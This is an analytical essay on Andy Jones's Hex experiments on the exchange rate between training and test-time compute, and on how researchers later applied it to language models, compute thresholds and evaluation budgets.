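In a later essay, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), Jones wrote that chess computers gained about 50 Elo a year for 40 years, but a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against them in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later: "Progress in chess was steady. Equivalence to humans was sudden." AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* broadly supports the claim of steady progress. It found mostly regular gains by the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress. The sudden equivalence follows from the Elo formula, although Jones's ten years is a little too short. Going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes about 760 points,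 or 15 years at 50 points a year.

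## 2021 to 2026: trading training compute for test-time compute

In Jones's main experiment, every program searched 64 positions before each move, both in training and in matches. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on language-model scaling laws, suggested varying that number only in matches. Jones had the snapshots from the 9×9 board play again, searching 1 to 512 positions per move, without further training.

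### Ten times the training, a fifteenth of the search

Each snapshot got stronger with a larger search, but its Elo followed an S-curve and levelled off. A well-trained snapshot with a small search could therefore match a less trained one with a large search. Jones compared combinations that reached the same Elo and found that ten times more training compute cut the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. This trade-off ended at a single-node search, where the program relies on the network alone.

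This steady rate describes the best combinations across many snapshots, and it doesn't continue indefinitely for any single snapshot. Once a snapshot's curve flattens, further search adds little without a better-trained network. The experiment also only covered searches from 1 node to 512, an increase of 2.7 orders of magnitude, which at Jones's rate would replace 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of about 200.

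Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to adjust a single set of weights to suit every position that might come up. One search therefore takes far less compute than a training run, but it helps with only one move, and the program has to search again for the next. This explains why the two kinds of compute can replace each other despite their very different scales, but it doesn't predict the figure of fifteen.

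### When a larger search is cheaper

Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how often people use the network. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network needs 500,000 FLOP per position, the size Jones found large enough for perfect play on 9×9. Suppose also that it reaches the same rating either with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training and a search of 16 nodes per move, or with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and a search of 240 nodes per move.

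The second option saves 9×10¹⁵ FLOP of training but adds 224 nodes to every move, which takes another 224 × 500,000, or about 1.1×10⁸ FLOP. The extra search uses up the training savings after about 80 million moves. A player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so the larger search uses less total compute for roughly the first two million games.

At the break-even point, a compromise costs less than either. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, includes a formula for the cheapest split. Suppose β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of inference compute. If T is total training compute and I is total inference compute over the network's lifetime, every combination

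(T·10^(−βt), I·10^(αt))

gives the same performance, whatever the value of t. At the cheapest combination, a small change in t leaves the total cost unchanged, which requires αI = βT. The developer should therefore spend a share α/(α + β) of all compute on training. For Jones's rate, with α = 1.18 and β = 1, this share is 54%. Here are the costs of 80 million moves:

| Training (FLOP) | Search per move (nodes) | All searches (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
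|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0×10¹⁶ | 16 | 6.4×10¹⁴ | 1.06×10¹⁶ |
| 3.1×10¹⁵ | 65 | 2.6×10¹⁵ | 5.7×10¹⁵ |
| 1.0×10¹⁵ | 240 | 9.6×10¹⁵ | 1.06×10¹⁶ |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that language-model companies should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, which is close to OpenAI's yearly output. This is a very rough calculation for one company, and the argument fails if developers have already used up the ways to trade one kind of compute for the other.

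### How the Hex figure reached arguments about language models

Epoch AI took its exchange rates from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. The report covers five techniques: training a smaller model on more data, tree search, pruning (removing weights from a trained network), repeated sampling, and chain of thought (having a language model write out its reasoning before answering). Its rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute by increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude.

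For tree search, the report gives a maximum exchange of 1.6 orders of magnitude in each direction, which drops suddenly to zero as the model approaches perfect performance. These figures probably rest on Jones's data, because the description closely fits Hex and few other tasks have a known level of perfect performance. If so, they don't independently confirm the Hex result. The general rule has broader support because it also draws on techniques Jones didn't use.

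In the essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) applied Jones's Hex result to language models, giving it as about 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute for one of training compute. At the time, language models could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Aschenbrenner wrote that if they learned to use millions, the four extra orders of magnitude might be worth three orders of magnitude of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That would be very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

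At Jones's rate, four orders of magnitude of test-time compute are worth 4/1.18, or 3.4, orders of training compute, so Aschenbrenner rounded down. The larger problem is that four orders is well beyond the 2.7 that Jones tested, and the Hex snapshots levelled off even within that range. Aschenbrenner's estimate applied only if a similar relationship held for language models, which he expected to need some extra training before they could plan and correct their own errors over long stretches. Three months later OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering.

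The philosopher Toby Ord turned the exchange into a general rule in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Citing Jones along with Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord wrote that one order of magnitude more inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order more pre-training, and suggested the formula

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

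Jones's rate is 1/1.18, or 0.85, inside Ord's range but above the 0.7 in the formula. Over four orders of magnitude of inference compute, a rate of 0.7 is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute and a rate of 0.85 to 3.4, a fourfold difference in training compute.

Ord was concerned about laws that single out models by their training compute, such as the EU AI Act with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained on 10²⁷. He acknowledged that many inference techniques hit a plateau, but pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without performance levelling off. However, o3 and o1-mini are different models, and in Hex, too, the best results kept improving across snapshots while each snapshot levelled off.

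By October, Ord had dropped the citation of Jones, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites only Villalobos and Atkinson for the claim that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The paper also says that gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude, which is closer to what Jones saw in Hex than a formula with no plateau.

### Search as a source of training data

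If search levels off so quickly, it may be most valuable for training the next model. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its searches, and Forethought describes how language-model developers could do the same. A model spends a lot of compute on each problem, the developer keeps the best solutions, and a new model is trained to produce answers of that quality with less compute. Repeating this cycle could raise performance well beyond the level at which any one model plateaus.

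Training on the results of search would also change the costs. A company pays only once for a large search used in training, but it pays for every answer if it runs the search for customers. Jones's exchange rate leaves out the benefit of such training because he kept the networks fixed while varying the search. Any comparison of finished language models has the same limitation. It can show that a small model with many attempts matches a large one on fairly easy questions, but not what a developer would gain by training on the successful attempts.

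### A 2026 estimate from language models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure the exchange rate between training and test-time compute in language models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute. It grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

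The headline estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The error may come from confusing a factor of 14 with 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 25.

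The corrected figure is almost identical to Jones's 1.18, but this is weak evidence that Hex and language models share an exchange rate. The figure comes from a single score on one benchmark. Each group of models also spans half an order of magnitude in training compute, so models from two groups nominally a factor of ten apart can differ by anything from about 3 to 30 times. For most closed models the training compute is an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to affect the ratio.

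The two results also use different units. Jones counted test-time compute in FLOP, but this estimate counts tokens, which take more compute to generate with a larger model. Under a common rule for efficient training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only 4.6 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Many developers depart from this rule, so 0.66 isn't a better estimate, but converting tokens to compute this way removes the agreement with Hex.

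Jones could also hold nearly everything except training and search constant, while the language models came from different companies and used different data and methods. The post's closest thing to a controlled comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. If the benefit of extra tokens varies this much between tasks, a single exchange rate between training and test-time compute can't describe them all.

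### Exact rules and checkable answers

The main objection to applying the Hex result to language models is that Hex has exact rules and a clear winner. A Hex program can always compute the legal moves and the position each one leads to, and every finished game shows whether the network's predictions were right. Most uses of language have neither a short list of moves nor an agreed winner.

In the 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang explained why tree search is hard to carry over from Go to language models. In Go, a network can estimate who is winning partway through a game, so the search can stop there instead of playing to the end. The board also limits the number of moves to consider. Guiding the search by visit counts works poorly for language because a model has so many possible next thoughts that it will almost never try the same one twice. The search might also favour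 steps that are obviously correct but do nothing to solve the problem.

Jang thought the question was still open and suggested that some form of looking ahead might return. It seemed more promising in mathematics than in a business negotiation, since a mathematician can often see that an approach has failed and go back to try another. Language models already do something similar without an explicit tree when they abandon an approach partway through their written reasoning and start again.

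Some other tasks are more like Hex because a program can check the answer. A computer can run code against tests or verify a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep one that works. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. When answers are hard to check, they put the limit at about 1.45 orders of inference for one of training. The trade therefore extends far beyond the range Jones tested in Hex when answers are easy to check, but its rate of two orders of inference for one of training is worse than the rate Jones found.

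In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the company's reasoning models, gave an example of why checking is so useful. A model that knows only a slow way to sort a list might eventually find a faster one. This could take a huge number of attempts, but recognising the faster method would be easy, since anyone can time the two programs.

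When there is no way to check answers, a model can make many attempts and choose the most common answer. According to Brown's (2026) lecture slides in *RL for LLMs*, this raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. Longer chains of thought have scaled much further. Brown describes o1 as working for seconds, o3 for minutes, and a later model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while systems in 2026 could work for days or weeks.

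The objection is therefore a strong reason not to apply Jones's exchange rate to language models in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can trade between training and test-time compute. Developers can train a model on questions with checkable answers, which helps even when nobody checks its answers later. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from groups of 16 attempts at each question, and its accuracy and the length of its reasoning rose together. A model trained this way can also reason at length about questions whose answers no program can check, although how much this helps is harder to measure.

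### Earlier work on poker and Go

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, said that Jones had "basically anticipated inference compute". But the idea that a program plays better with more time to think is much older, and researchers had measured large gains from it in modern systems before 2021. In his slides, Brown traces the history through poker and AlphaGo Zero without mentioning Jones. In 2015, a poker program from Brown's group lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. Brown then worked on planning during play, and in 2017 a new program beat top professionals. AlphaGo Zero's network was also much weaker without search.

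Brown made the case for inference compute in a February 2023 podcast, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), more than a year and a half before OpenAI announced o1. The earlier poker and Go results had shown that search helps a given program. Jones varied both training and search across many networks and measured how much of one could replace the other.

### Publishing performance against compute

If performance depends on test-time compute, a single benchmark score is incomplete. A Hex snapshot has one Elo rating with a 1-node search and a much higher one with 512 nodes, and neither is its "true" rating. According to The Transcript Desk, Brown argued that a single score made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but stopped making sense once models could improve their answers by reasoning longer. Brown praised the organisers of the ARC puzzle benchmark for plotting scores against cost. In the abstract of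 a 2026 conference talk (*Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*), Brown proposes using such curves to evaluate models generally.

A curve can also show when the better choice depends on the budget. If one model does well with few tokens and another improves faster as the budget grows, a single score for each doesn't show where the second overtakes the first.

Whether a model appears dangerous in safety tests can depend on the budget. Brown says that companies usually test for catastrophic abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, on budgets below $100 per evaluation, while a determined government could spend $10 million, at least 100,000 times as much. Brown wants companies to project their results to larger budgets and to use expensive runs as a preview, since an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 a year later.

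The Hex curves suggest caution about such projections. Extending a straight line from the steep part of a snapshot's curve would overestimate performance at larger searches, while extending one from the flat beginning of an S-curve would underestimate it. Projection is even harder for systems that work on one task for months. As Brown acknowledges in the slides, running a model for a month is the only way to know for certain how it will behave after that long.
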